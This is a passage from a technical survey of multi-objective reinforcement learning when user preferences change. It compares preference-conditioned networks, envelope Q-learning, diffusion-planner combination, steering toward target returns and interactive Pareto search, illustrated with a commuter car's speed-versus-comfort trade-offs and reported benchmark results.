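The test was Minecart, in which an agent that sees only images drives a cart from a base to one of five mines, digs up two kinds of ore and returns to sell them. The reward vector records how much of each ore it sold and how much fuel it used, and the weights act as prices. One mine yields plenty of both ores, but if only one ore is valuable, the other wastes space in the cart, so a mine with only the valuable ore is better. The seven best policies are staying at the base, for when fuel is too expensive, and going to one of three mines, either quickly or slowly.

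Abels and colleagues changed the weights in two ways. In the *sparse* scenario, the weights jumped to a new random vector every 50,000 steps. In the *regular* scenario, the weights moved in a straight line to a random target over ten episodes, then began moving to another. The figures are average regret per episode over ten runs, with an ordinary replay buffer and with Diverse Experience Replay (DER).

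| Method | Sparse | Sparse, DER | Regular | Regular, DER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioned network | 0.253 | 0.180 | 0.222 | 0.219 |
| Same, trained on current weights only | 0.347 | 0.210 | 0.221 | 0.240 |
| Same, trained on random past weights only | 0.288 | 0.220 | 0.278 | 0.287 |
| A separate network for each stored policy | 0.255 | 0.191 | 0.718 | 0.746 |
| One network without a weight input | 0.324 | 0.285 | 0.398 | 0.430 |

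Sparse changes resemble the hospital trip, and for these the buffer mattered more than the network design. With an ordinary buffer, the conditioned network and the stored networks had similar regret. The DER buffer reduced regret by at least a quarter for both. Over the last 250,000 steps their regret was still similar, at 0.068 for the conditioned network and 0.063 for the stored networks, but the conditioned network reached that level sooner.

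When the weights changed regularly, the stored networks did worse than a single network that ignored the weights. An agent that switches between stored policies has to compare their estimated values. These estimates were inaccurate because none of the networks trained long enough on any one set of weights, so the agent kept returning to old policies whose values it had overestimated. The conditioned network trains on every set of weights throughout, so the regular changes didn't hurt its performance. DER barely affected it because the recent data was already varied.

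Removing the second loss term barely changed regret in this scenario (0.221 without it, 0.222 with it), presumably because the current weights soon returned to every region anyway. The term did help when the weights stayed still for a long time. It also helped in a simpler game about a submarine that collects treasure, where removing it raised regret under regular changes from 0.029 to 0.040. Abels and colleagues conclude that their network dominates all the alternatives. Its overall results justify calling it the best all-round choice of 2019, but several of the comparisons were ties.

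### Learning for one preference from another

The conditioned network computes each target with a single set of weights, so what it has learned for one preference reaches another only indirectly, through the shared parameters. Yang, Sun and Narasimhan (2019), in *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation*, proposed *envelope Q-learning*, which also searches over the weights that it feeds into the network:

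$$\mathbf{y} = \mathbf{r} + \gamma\, \mathbf{Q}(s', a^*; \mathbf{w}^*), \qquad (a^*, \mathbf{w}^*) = \arg\max_{a',\,\mathbf{w}'} \; \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{Q}(s',a';\mathbf{w}')$$

The user's weights $\mathbf{w}$ still determine how much each vector is worth. The other weights $\mathbf{w}'$ only give access to more vectors.

Suppose the car's network has learned A's vector, (9, 2), for a speed weight of 0.9, but still outputs C's vector, (2, 9), for a speed weight of 0.7. A conditioned network training at 0.7 uses only its output for 0.7, which is worth 4.1. The envelope update also finds (9, 2), which is worth 6.9 at these weights, and uses it in the target. Envelope Q-learning makes this comparison in every update, while an agent with stored policies makes it once after each change. The risk is that an overestimated vector anywhere in the weight space can spread to other weights.

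Yang and colleagues prove that the exact version of this update converges. They define the distance between two sets of estimates as the largest difference in utility for any state, action and weights. Each update reduces the distance to the best estimates to at most γ times its previous value, because the maximum over a set of options can't change by more than the largest change in any one option. With γ = 0.9, ten updates leave at most 35% of the original error.

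The theorem guarantees the right utility but not a unique vector. At a speed weight of exactly 1/3, policies B and C are both worth 6.67, so their vectors, (6, 7) and (2, 9), count as the same answer. The distance used is a *pseudo-metric*, which means different objects can be at distance zero. Such ties are harmless if the weights describe the user correctly. A larger limitation is that the theorem covers exact updates over all possible weights, whereas the working algorithm uses a neural network and searches only a random sample of weights.

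The loss also shifts gradually during training, from the squared difference between the vectors $\mathbf{y}$ and $\mathbf{Q}$ to the difference between their utilities. The first loss keeps the estimates close to returns that are possible, but it is hard to minimise because the best vector jumps from one policy to another as the weights change. The second pulls the estimates towards higher utility.

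Yang and colleagues compared envelope Q-learning with a version they describe as equivalent to the conditioned network with DER. In one task, the agent descends a binary tree with 64 leaves. Each leaf carries a fruit with different amounts of six nutrients and is the best choice for some weights. They scored how completely and accurately each method recovered the 64 solutions, where 1 is perfect. Envelope Q-learning scored 0.987 and the conditioned network 0.914. In a restaurant-booking dialogue, where users differ in how much they value success and brevity, envelope Q-learning had an average utility of 2.65, compared with 2.38 for the conditioned network. In the video game Super Mario Bros., with five objectives, the averages were 321 for envelope Q-learning and 163 for the conditioned network, though the standard deviations over five runs were 147 and 78. The two methods were nearly equal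 on a version of the submarine game.

These results are better than the conditioned network's, but unlike those, they measure only performance after training. The agents first trained on randomly drawn weights and then faced the test weights. No user's preferences changed during learning, so the scores don't include the regret a user would have experienced during that time.

### Recovering hidden weights

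After training, the envelope agent can also adapt to a user who doesn't state any weights, if it receives a single overall score for its behaviour. The network stays fixed. The agent models the hidden weights as coming from a bell-shaped distribution, draws weights from it, acts on them, and shifts the centre towards weights that earned higher scores. This is much faster than learning a new policy because the agent has only a few numbers to find.

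In the fruit tree, Yang and colleagues set up six tasks, each with a hidden preference for a single nutrient. After 15 episodes, the agent had put between 0.75 and 0.96 of the weight on the correct nutrient. Any weights in the same region select the same fruit, so an estimate of 0.75 may be enough for the agent, but the scores aren't enough to determine the exact weights.

Super Mario was harder. With 100 episodes and one hidden objective in each of five tasks, the agent gave the correct objective the largest weight in only three tasks, though Yang and colleagues describe the results as well aligned with the true preferences. When only coins counted, the agent put 0.70 of the weight on coins. When only time counted, it gave slightly more weight to staying alive than to time, and when only defeating enemies counted, it gave 0.39 to coins and 0.23 to enemies.

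A commuter would have to rate 15 trips before the car could adapt to the new priorities, and those priorities would have to stay the same throughout. That may be acceptable after a lasting change, such as having a new baby who sleeps in the back seat, but it doesn't help when priorities change for a single urgent trip to a hospital.

### When the weights may change before the trip ends

The training targets in both 2019 methods use the same user weights before and after each step, so the agent learns to plan as if the user's current preferences will last until the end of the episode, even if it can respond immediately when they change.

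Buet-Golfouse and Pahwa instead model how preferences develop over time. They include the preference weights in the state, so a change of weights is a transition like any other, and the agent explores situations and preferences together. They apply this approach to deep Q-learning and to actor-critic methods, which train one network to act and another to evaluate the actions.

The best decision now can depend on how likely the weights are to change later. Suppose the car must choose between a quiet road, where only policy C is possible, and a main road, where it can follow A or B. An emergency call may come just after it chooses. A car that assumes constant weights takes the quiet road, because C is worth 6.9 and B is worth 6.7. If the probability of a call is $p$, the quiet road is worth $6.9 - 4.2p$ and the main road $6.7 + 1.6p$. The main road is better once $p$ exceeds about 3.4%, because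 it keeps a fast option open.

This requires a reasonable estimate of $p$, and emergencies are too rare for a car to learn it from one commuter. *Time-Consistent Robust Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning via a Bellman–Isaacs Weight-Adversary Recursion* needs no such estimate because it prepares the agent for the worst case. It models the preference as something an adversary can adjust at every step, with a penalty for abrupt changes. Without that penalty, the adversary could always jump to whichever objective the agent had just neglected. An agent prepared for the worst case will probably serve a user with stable preferences less well.

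### Robots with adjustable manners

By 2024 researchers were putting preference-conditioned policies on physical robots. de Heuvel, Sethuraman and Bennewitz (2024), in *Demonstration-Enhanced Adaptive Multi-Objective Robot Navigation*, trained a wheeled robot to drive past a person to a goal. The user can adjust the weights for keeping a distance from the person, efficiency, and imitating a demonstrated path. A fourth entry in the reward vector covers reaching the goal and avoiding collisions, and its weight is always one. The three adjustable rewards all range from −10 to 0, so differences in units don't change what a given weight means for each objective.

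The demonstration objective lets a user ask for a style that would be hard to write as a formula. De Heuvel and colleagues turned a path into a reward by first training a policy to copy it, then running that policy with increasing amounts of random noise. They assumed that noisier runs were worse imitations and trained a reward model on the resulting rankings. The path came from a script, not a user. The robot approaches the person, circles them at one metre, and then heads for the goal. They designed the path to conflict with both other objectives, which makes it easy to see whether the weights have any effect.

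Changing the weights changed the robot's behaviour. With all the adjustable weight on distance, the robot's closest approach averaged 1.18 metres, compared with 0.64 metres for a policy trained only to reach the goal safely. With all of it on the demonstration, the robot's path matched the script most closely. The robot reached its goal in all 3,300 simulated runs. Two simpler policies that also received the weights as an input succeeded in 45% and 55% of their runs.

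The successful policy used PD-MORL, a 2023 method that reuses each transition with different preferences, runs parallel simulations that each explore part of the preference space, and penalises value vectors that point in a different direction from the (rescaled) preference vector. The simpler policies did none of this and used a different base algorithm. The comparison therefore shows that adding the weights to the input isn't enough by itself, but not which difference mattered.

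De Heuvel and colleagues then ran the policy on two real robots, one of which it had never controlled in simulation, and neither robot hit anything. The robots responded less clearly to the weights when the person was walking, because the policy had trained only with people who stood still. The tests were also an easier task than driving a car, since the robots had a top speed of half a metre per second and exact information about where the person was.

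The perfect success rate in the simulated test doesn't cover users who want some of all three adjustable objectives, because each of the 33 weight vectors tested gives weight to at most two.

### Combining separate planners at run time

A conditioned policy has to train on all its objectives together, so a new objective usually means training it again. Li, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *TORA*, train one planner for each objective and combine the planners only when the user supplies weights. They work offline, meaning that the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded trajectories and never experiments. TORA, short for "Train Once, Realign Anytime", has four steps:

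1. A *diffusion model* learns to generate plausible plans, which are sequences of future states. It does this by learning to remove noise from recorded plans that the designers have corrupted.
2. For each objective, a copy of the model trains on pairs of recorded plans and learns to favour the one with the higher return on that objective.
3. When the agent needs a plan, it starts from random noise. At each stage of noise removal, every planner predicts the noise, and the agent uses the average of these predictions, weighted by the user's preferences.
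4. A further network works out which actions lead from each planned state to the next.

Step 3 resembles the failed method of adding up separate networks' estimates, but it combines something different. Let $p_{\text{ref}}(\tau)$ be the original model's probability for a plan $\tau$. A planner trained to favour objective $i$ while staying close to that model ideally has the distribution $p_i(\tau) \propto p_{\text{ref}}(\tau)\, e^{R_i(\tau)/\beta}$, where $R_i$ is the plan's return and β sets how closely the planner must stay to the original model. Because the weights sum to one,

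$$\sum_i w_i \log p_i(\tau) = \log p_{\text{ref}}(\tau) + \frac{1}{\beta} \sum_i w_i R_i(\tau) + \text{constant}$$

The right-hand side describes the ideal planner for the user's weighted sum. Every term refers to the same complete plan, so the turn at the junction is the same in each term.

In the motorway example, suppose the original model assigns equal probability to all three plans and β is 1. The speed planner chooses the (6, 7) back road 5% of the time and the comfort planner 12%. Combined at equal weights, the two planners choose it 79% of the time.

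The formula is exact only for finished plans. The agent adds the predictions while the plans are still noisy, so the sum is approximate, because adding noise to two distributions and then combining them gives a different result from combining them first and then adding noise. A distribution over whole plans can also favour plans that depend on good luck, such as a run of green lights. Li and colleagues accordingly list highly random environments among TORA's weaknesses, along with discrete actions and unreliable data.

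TORA was tested on four simulated robots, each with two objectives, such as speed and energy saving, at 501 different weightings of those objectives. Performance was measured by *hypervolume*, the area covering all pairs of returns that at least one of the agent's results matches or beats on both objectives. Among methods that train without preference weights, TORA had the highest hypervolume on three robots and was about level with the best on the fourth. Its hypervolume was also close to that of MODULI, a diffusion planner trained with those weights, though slightly lower on one robot.

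Hypervolume doesn't depend on which result the agent produced for which request. A car that drove like A when the commuter asked for C, and like C when the commuter asked for A, would still have a perfect hypervolume. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the measure doesn't fully capture adaptability. In a second, more practical set of tests, with reward and safety as the two objectives, they tried a range of weights and kept the ones with the highest reward among those that met the safety limit. TORA met the limit on all six tasks, but on two of them it earned far less reward than the best safe competitor (0.42 against 0.76, and 0.16 against 0.60).

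The design's main attraction is that an objective can be added later. The argument for this is convincing because the existing planners don't need to change, but the reported tests all have two objectives from the start, so they don't show how well a third planner would fit in. *Continual Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning via Reward Model Rehearsal* addresses the same problem for agents that are still learning, and proposes an agent network that can itself change to accommodate new objectives.

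Offline training also brings back the problem of old experience. Lin, Yu and colleagues call it the "preference-inconsistent demonstration problem" in *Policy-regularized Offline Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*. An offline agent cannot collect new data, so if nobody in the recordings drove fast, no choice of weights will produce a good fast driver.

### What a weight vector leaves out

All these methods assume that utility is a weighted sum, or at least train for one, so no setting of the weights will yield policy E, which suits the commuter who insists on a minimum level of comfort. *Pluralistic AI Alignment Requires Inference-Time Multi-Objective Control* makes a related distinction between objectives that an agent may trade off and constraints that should remain non-negotiable. The navigating robot approximates a constraint by not letting the user adjust collision avoidance and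 by deducting 1,000 points for a collision. This worked in simulation, but the penalty is still part of a sum, so enough other reward could in principle outweigh it.

Performance also depends on which weights the agent has trained on. The conditioned network trains only on weights its user has had, so if a commuter's speed weight has always been between 0.1 and 0.35, the network has never trained at 0.9. At that weight it has to extrapolate, and the car might drive worse than it would under any policy the network has learned. A car with stored policies would at least begin with one it had already tested.

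When there are many objectives, drawing the training weights uniformly at random gives the agent little practice with extreme priorities. The probability that a particular objective gets more than 0.9 of the total weight is $0.1^{d-1}$ for $d$ objectives, which is 10% with two objectives, 0.1% with four and one in 100,000 with six. Emergencies in which only one objective matters are therefore among the rarest cases in training, and failing in them would barely change a test score averaged over uniformly drawn weights. The designer could train on extreme weights more often, which seems clearly worthwhile for a car that may have to reach a hospital.

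More recent work extends the approach but still requires weights. Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, condition a language model on preferences through its prompt. *Near-Minimax Multi-Objective RL under Predictable Adversarial Preferences and Preference-Free Exploration* covers preferences that change from one trial to the next or arrive only after the agent has collected its data. Its method keeps a separate estimate for each goal and combines them when someone specifies a preference.

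Someone still has to express that request in numbers, which people often cannot do. Li and colleagues give this as a reason not to label training data with weights, but it applies equally to TORA's users, who have to supply the weights at run time. *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (2026) adds a translation step before the conditioned policy. The system combines the user's feedback with information about the robot's surroundings to form explicit rules of behaviour, then converts these into the weight vector the policy needs. A user could then ask the robot to keep away from people without specifying a weight such as 0.6 or 0.8, but a mistake in the translation would make even a perfect policy pursue the wrong priorities.

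## Letting the user move a target while the agent learns

A user can name the result they want, such as an average of 7.5 for speed and 4.5 for comfort, instead of weighting the objectives. None of the car's policies has this return, but a car that alternates between policy A, which returns (9, 2), and policy B, which returns (6, 7), averages (7.5, 4.5). If the commuter later asks for (8, 3.67), the car should make two trips with A for every trip with B. Revising the target while the agent is still learning is called an *interactive target update*.

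Preference weights cannot express this update. At a speed weight of 5/8, A, B and every mixture of the two have the same utility, 6.375, so the weights don't favour one mixture over another. At any other speed weight, no mixture of A and B is best. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) proves that linear weights can reach every weakly Pareto-optimal policy (one that no other policy beats on all objectives at once) if the agent may choose at random. Without random choice, they may miss some. But a policy counts as reached if it is a best one for some weights, even if it ties with many others, and a target breaks such ties.

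### Steering an average

Mannor and Shimkin (2001) introduce the idea with a thermostat in *The Steering Approach for Multi-Criteria Reinforcement Learning*. To keep the average temperature within a range, a controller can turn on the cooler when the average is too high and the heater when it is too low. It doesn't need to find the setting that would hold the temperature steady. A greenhouse is harder because the grower also cares about humidity, and the acceptable humidity depends on the temperature. The target is a region on a graph of temperature against humidity, and the average may have to move in any direction to reach it.

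Their algorithm splits this task into ordinary learning problems:

1. The designer picks a finite set of directions in the space of reward vectors. For each direction $\mathbf{u}_j$, a separate learner looks for the policy that maximises the single reward $\mathbf{u}_j \cdot \mathbf{r}$.
2. The agent keeps a running average $\bar{\mathbf{r}}$ of every reward vector since it started.
3. Each time the agent returns to a chosen reference state, it finds $\mathbf{c}$, the point of the target region closest to $\bar{\mathbf{r}}$. If the average is already inside the region, the agent can do anything.
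4. Otherwise it follows the learner whose direction is closest to that of $\mathbf{c} - \bar{\mathbf{r}}$ until it next returns to the reference state.

For the commuter's car, the reference state could be the garage, so the car would choose one policy per outing.

No single policy has to hit the target. The agent only needs, for every average outside the region, a policy whose expected return $\mathbf{G}$ lies level with $\mathbf{c}$ or beyond it:

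$$(\mathbf{G} - \mathbf{c}) \cdot (\mathbf{c} - \bar{\mathbf{r}}) \ge 0$$

The reason this is enough goes back to David Blackwell's work on repeated games in 1956. Let $d_n$ be the distance from the average to the target after $n$ trips, and let $K$ be the largest possible squared distance between one trip's return and $\mathbf{c}$. Adding one more trip to the average gives

$$(n+1)^2 d_{n+1}^2 \;\le\; n^2 d_n^2 + 2n\,(\bar{\mathbf{r}} - \mathbf{c}) \cdot (\mathbf{G}_{n+1} - \mathbf{c}) + K$$

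The condition makes the middle term zero or negative on average, so $n^2 d_n^2$ grows by at most $K$ per trip. The distance is therefore at most about $\sqrt{K/n}$, which approaches zero as the number of trips grows.

An agent with a finite set of directions may have to accept a slightly enlarged target. A closer match needs more directions, and their number grows exponentially with the number of objectives. Mannor and Shimkin used nine directions in a simulated greenhouse, where the agent chose one of three curves relating temperature to humidity and "nature" chose the point on the curve. In the run they show, the average mostly moved along the edge of the target region, and they note that two of the nine directions would have been enough.

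The guarantee holds even if nature, or another agent, behaves arbitrarily. Without such an opponent, the car could also reach (8, 3.67) by choosing A at random two-thirds of the time, but steering has the advantage of correcting itself. If a month of heavy traffic lowers the average speed, a steering agent makes up the difference afterwards, while an agent that chooses at random does not adjust.

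Steering is useful when a user's preferences change, because the learned policies are essentially independent of the target. Mannor and Shimkin point out that the user can therefore modify the target while the agent is running, without restarting the learning.

A user should probably state the target as minimum levels rather than an exact point. If the average is (7.5, 4.5) and the target is exactly (8, 3.67), the direction towards it is about (0.51, −0.86), which penalises comfort. A learner for that direction would prefer a needlessly rough policy with a return of (8, 0) to policy A, even though A is better on both objectives. If the target is "at least 8 for speed and at least 3.67 for comfort", the direction becomes (1, 0), which rewards speed without penalising comfort.

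### w-steering and Q-steering

A car reliably returns to its garage, but many agents don't know in advance which states they will revisit. Vamplew, Issabekov and colleagues (2017), in *Steering approaches to Pareto-optimal multiobjective reinforcement learning*, developed two algorithms that extend geometric steering, *w-steering* and *Q-steering*. The interactive version of Q-steering works like this:

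1. The agent learns several *base policies*, each for a different weighted sum of the objectives.
2. The user names a target point.
3. The agent updates its running average of the rewards and follows the base policy that should bring the average closer to the target.
4. The user looks at a plot of the returns that the base policies achieve and can move the target.
5. The agent steers towards the new target with the same base policies, and continues to learn.

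No choice of weights makes E the best policy, so base policies trained on weighted sums can't include it. This doesn't matter when only the average counts, because using B three times as often as C is faster on average than E and equally comfortable.

w-steering adapts the earlier method directly. It switches policies in recurrent states, which the designer has to identify beforehand. Q-steering drops this requirement. Its name refers to the value estimates of Q-learning, which are available in every state.

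In benchmark tests, Vamplew and colleagues found that Q-steering and w-steering both performed substantially better than stationary deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state. This was expected, since a mixture of policies can reach targets that no single policy can. Q-steering did significantly better than w-steering when the agent had no information about recurrent states.

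They also demonstrated the interactive version, in which a person sees the Pareto front and adjusts the target during learning. In another task, Q-steering controlled the battery of a home with solar panels, this time using function approximation, which estimates values with a formula instead of storing one for every state. The battery task is meant to illustrate that the method applies more broadly, so it is weaker evidence than the benchmark comparisons.

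Zeng (2025), in *Learning a Policy from User Preferences*, points out two weaknesses of Q-steering. It needs a lot of memory, which makes it hard to scale, and it can fail to converge to an optimal policy when the user strongly favours one objective. The second weakness is serious for the hospital trip, where speed is almost all that matters.

The plot of the base policies' returns matters because users can easily ask for the impossible. Suppose the commuter asks for (9, 7), which combines A's speed with B's comfort. The car can only approach the nearest average it can achieve, about (6.8, 5.7), by using B on 74% of trips. But which average is nearest depends on the units. If the designer had measured comfort on a scale with twice as many points, the same request would lead to B on 92% of trips. The scale would then act as a set of preference weights that nobody had chosen. A commuter who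 can see the plot can avoid this by picking a point on the front.

More recently, Siddique, Li and Cao (2025) also found benefits in mixing policies. In *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, they report that non-stationary and stochastic policies treat the objectives more fairly than stationary deterministic ones. However, they aim to balance the objectives rather than to follow a target that the user can move.

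### How long the old trips count

Suppose the car has made 100 trips, half with A and half with B, when the commuter moves the target from (7.5, 4.5) to (8, 3.67). Two-thirds of all trips must now be A trips. The car makes the next 50 trips with A, which brings the total to 100 A trips and 50 B trips. Only then does it start to mix A and B in the new proportion. The commuter asked for slightly less comfort (3.67 instead of 4.5) but gets a comfort score of 2 for those 50 trips. If the commuter then goes back to the old target, the car has to make 50 B trips in a row.

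After a larger change, the agent can pass over a policy that meets the new target exactly. Suppose the car has made 100 trips with C, at (2, 9), and the commuter now asks for (6, 7), which is what B provides. The geometric rule selects A for the next 65 trips to offset the slow trips in the average. During those trips, the commuter gets a comfort score of 2 instead of the requested 7.

Hayes and colleagues write that a Q-steering agent "can immediately adapt" to a new target. That is true of its policy, which can change at the next decision, but the average takes much longer to reach the target. Mannor and Shimkin do not discuss this delay. It doesn't affect their theorem, which is about the long-run average, because any finite number of old trips eventually stops mattering. But a commuter who makes two trips a day would notice 50 trips of overcorrection.

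The agent could restart the average whenever the user moves the target, or it could discount old trips, for instance by making the new average 90% of the old one plus 10% of the latest return. Neither of these simple remedies appears in their paper. The table shows how many trips each version needs to move the average from (7.5, 4.5) to (8, 3.67).

| Type of average | Change after 100 trips | Change after 1,000 trips |
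|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 50 | 500 |
| Restarted at the change | 3 | 3 |
| Discounted by 10% per trip | 4 | 4 |

A restart works well if the user announces the change, as they do here. But a user who moves the target every few trips never gets the mixture they asked for, because the car keeps restarting. Discounting needs no announcement, but the average never settles. One B trip moves it from (8, 3.67) to (7.8, 4), however long the car has been driving. The convergence proof is for the lifetime average and doesn't apply to a discounted one.

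The lifetime average is still the right choice for some targets. If the commuter has a fuel allowance for the year and lowers it in July, the fuel burned in spring still counts, and the car should make up for it. But restarting the average looks clearly better for preferences about driving style, because someone who has come to prefer a faster ride wants faster trips from now on and doesn't need the car to compensate for the earlier slow ones.

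### When every trip has to be acceptable

Steering controls only the average, so it suits users whose satisfaction depends on averages, as in SER. Under ESR, where the utility of each trip counts, it can produce very poor results. Suppose a trip is worth its speed score to the commuter if its comfort score is at least 3, and nothing otherwise. Alternating between A and B averages (7.5, 4.5), which is worth 7.5 under SER. But every A trip is worthless to this commuter, so the mixture is worth only 3 under ESR, half of what always using B would give. The agent can't detect this because it uses only the distance between the average and the target. All 50 of the A trips after the target moved would be unacceptable to the commuter.

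Mannor and Shimkin describe the same problem in their thermostat example. People care about the temperature at each moment, so an average of 20 degrees is no use if it is 5 degrees half the time and 35 the other half. They suggest measuring the fraction of time the temperature is outside the range and setting a target of zero for it. The car could likewise have a third objective, with a reward of −1 for each trip whose comfort score is below 3. A's return would then be (9, 2, −1), and a target of zero for the third entry would rule out regular use of A.

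This remedy works well if the commuter's minimum is known in advance and stays the same. If the minimum changes from 3 to 5, the third reward changes too, and the agent has to learn its values again. The target also applies to the long-run fraction of unacceptable trips, which can approach zero even if the car makes some.

In *Conciliator Steering*, Pyykölä, Bochenina and Ruotsalainen (2024) aim at ESR from the start. They want feedback that is precise enough for an algorithm but easy for a person to give. Their method combines a priority order over the objectives with a technique called reward transfer. A priority order is easy to revise. For example, a passenger on the way to a hospital can put speed ahead of comfort without thinking about weights or target points.

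An order alone, however, contains very little information. A car that followed it strictly would always choose A for "speed first" and C for "comfort first". It would never choose B, even though B is the best policy for a wide range of weights. A method that serves commuters who want B therefore needs another source of information about how much of one objective they would give up for another.

Pyykölä and colleagues tested Conciliator steering on Deep Sea Treasure, a game in which a submarine collects treasure. They report that it found the policies users prefer with simple interaction and negligible bias, and that this had not been possible before. The test seems too easy to support such a broad claim. In the classic form of the game, each move has a fixed result, so a deterministic policy has the same return in every episode, and its utility is the same under SER and ESR. A game with chance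 events would be a much better test of whether the method achieves its aim under ESR. Pyykölä and colleagues also report that the method used a fraction of the energy needed to train a small image classifier on the same laptop, but a comparison with other multi-objective methods would have been more useful.

### Narrowing the search around a favourite

A user may find it difficult to name a target before seeing what the agent can do. Zeng's method asks an easier question, namely which of the agent's current policies the user likes best. It builds on PGMORL, an evolutionary method that trains a population of policies and predicts which combinations of policy and weights will improve the Pareto front most. The interactive version has these steps:

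1. The agent trains six policies with evenly spread weights. It doesn't consult the user at this stage, because the policies still behave too erratically to be worth comparing.
2. The user sees the returns of the policies that no other policy dominates and picks a favourite, with return $\mathbf{z}$.
3. The agent computes a lower bound for each objective, where a constant δ sets how much slack to allow:
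$$\ell_i = z_i - \delta \sqrt{|z_i|}$$
4. It excludes from further training every policy that falls below the bound on any objective. The prediction model then chooses which of the remaining policies to train next, and with which weights.
5. After this training, the user picks a favourite again.

Suppose the commuter picks B, at (6, 7), and δ is 0.5. The bounds are then about 4.8 for speed and 5.7 for comfort, which exclude A, C and similar policies. As the user picks better policies, the bounds rise and the search narrows to one part of the front.

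Zeng notes that users can still change their minds, because the agent keeps its older policies and the user can select one from outside the current bounds. But those policies have not been trained since the bounds excluded them. If the commuter's emergency comes late in training, the only fast policy available may be a poor early version of A. A steering agent that learns all its base policies throughout would avoid this, but it would use training time on policies the user may never want. The narrower search therefore suits a user who is gradually working out what they want, but not one whose priorities may change suddenly.

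The method was faster than the ordinary search only for some preferences. Zeng compared it with PGMORL on two simulated tasks. In one, a car has to get out of a valley quickly or with little fuel, and in the other, a two-legged "cheetah" has to run fast or with little effort. Each task had three target returns. The table shows how many of five runs produced a policy that reached the target within 5 million steps for the car and 7.5 million for the cheetah.

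| Task and target | Interactive | PGMORL |
|---|---|---|
| Car, balanced | 5 | 5 |
| Car, mainly time | 5 | 0 |
| Car, mainly fuel | 5 | 3 |
| Cheetah, balanced | 3 | 5 |
| Cheetah, mainly speed | 1 | 4 |
| Cheetah, mainly low effort | 5 | 1 |

Neither method failed on the balanced target for the car, but PGMORL was slightly faster (2.0 million steps on average, compared with 2.4 million). Zeng suggests that a broad search can reach a balanced policy from several sides, such as by training first for speed and then for economy. The interactive search does better with one-sided targets because it doesn't waste training on the other end of the front.

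The cheetah's results for speed don't fit this explanation, since that target is also one-sided. The bounds seem to have kept the agent from exploring enough. It got stuck in local optima, meaning policies that no small change improves, and the simulated user repeatedly picked the same policy. In a separate test on the cheetah, one run ended with no policies left inside the bounds. Zeng proposes relaxing the bounds when progress stalls, which would be worth trying before using the method on a harder task.

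The interactive approach was also compared with a two-stage approach that consulted the user only after training. PGMORL first produced a whole Pareto front, and E-NAUTILUS then guided the user to a favourite policy. Neither approach was better in every case. On the cheetah task with balanced preferences, the two-stage policies generally dominated the interactive ones.

Formulas stood in for the users in all of these tests. In one set of tests they picked the policy with the highest weighted sum, and in the runs in the table they picked the one closest to the target. Their preferences never changed, so the experiments don't test whether the method can follow a user whose preferences do. A real person might do better than the formulas, because someone who saw no progress could pick a different policy and so move the bounds. But people get tired, and the user has to make a new choice after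 every round of training. Zeng leaves the effect of that fatigue to future work, and suggests predicting the user's choices or asking for them less often.

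## Adapting to non-linear preferences, and measuring it

Preference weights set a fixed exchange rate between objectives. With weights of 0.3 on speed and 0.7 on comfort, a point of comfort is worth about 2.3 points of speed, whether the ride is already smooth or is making the passenger sick. But a commuter might need a comfort score of 7.5 before speed matters at all, and gain nothing from comfort above that score. No single set of weights can represent this commuter's preferences both below and above the threshold.

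*Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences* (Peng, Tian and Fain, 2025) illustrates the problem with a taxi that serves two neighbourhoods. In the time it has left, the taxi can complete three rides in the first neighbourhood, two in the second, or one in each, so the possible returns are (3, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1). Like the car's policy E, the balanced option is not the best choice under any weights, even though neither of the others dominates it. A utility function that multiplies the two scores ranks it first, because the other two options have a utility of zero.

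Choosing a single reward more cleverly usually doesn't help either. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) cites a result by Skalse and Abate that, for most multi-objective or risk-sensitive tasks, no scalar reward based only on the current situation can represent the task.

### Why the past matters

Most of the methods described so far rely on some version of the Bellman update, the backward step of value iteration. The update works for a weighted sum because the utility of a trip is then the utility of its past plus the utility of its future. The car's next action doesn't change the past part, so the car can ignore it.

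This no longer holds when the commuter's preferences include a threshold, such as a minimum of 7.5 points of comfort. Suppose the car is halfway through a trip and can take a fast road, which adds (4, 1) for speed and comfort, or a smooth road, which adds (1, 4). If it has already collected 7 points of comfort, it should take the fast road, because it will still finish with 8. If it has collected only 4, it needs the smooth road to reach the minimum. The best action therefore depends on the rewards already collected, even when the car's location and options are the same. The car can't choose using future rewards alone, because neither road provides 7.5 points of comfort by itself, so both look worthless.

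In general, if $\mathbf{R}^-$ is the return so far and $\mathbf{R}^+$ is the return still to come, then for a non-linear $u$

$$\max_\pi \mathbb{E}\big[u(\mathbf{R}^- + \mathbf{R}^+)\big] \;\neq\; u(\mathbf{R}^-) + \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\big[u(\mathbf{R}^+)\big]$$

Hayes and colleagues say this inequality is why many reinforcement-learning methods cannot optimise ESR, the criterion that applies the utility function to each episode separately.

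Applying the utility function to each step would restore the Bellman update, but it can change the problem drastically. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for the Expected Utility of the Return* (Roijers, Steckelmacher and Nowé, 2018) describes a cook who has a limited time to catch fish at a river and gather wood in a forest. Grilling one fish takes two pieces of wood, so the utility is the number of fish or half the number of pieces of wood (rounded down), whichever is smaller. One fish or one piece of wood is worth nothing on its own, so every step would have a reward of zero.

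The cook's best action also depends on the past. With five steps left, a cook at the river who already has two fish should go to the forest, which takes one step, and try to collect four pieces of wood. A cook who has caught nothing should fish for another step or two.

The solution is to treat the accumulated reward as part of the state. Peng and colleagues prove that a modified Bellman update works if the value depends on the state $s$, the accumulated reward $\mathbf{R}$ and the number of steps left $t$. Without discounting, it is

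$$V(s, \mathbf{R}, t) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\; V\big(s',\, \mathbf{R} + \mathbf{r}(s,a),\, t-1\big), \qquad V(s, \mathbf{R}, 0) = u(\mathbf{R})$$

The agent applies the utility function only when no steps are left, and then works backwards. To keep the computation finite, Peng and colleagues round the accumulated rewards to a grid. This is manageable with few objectives. If each accumulated reward can take 100 values, every state has 10,000 combinations with two objectives, but a trillion with six.

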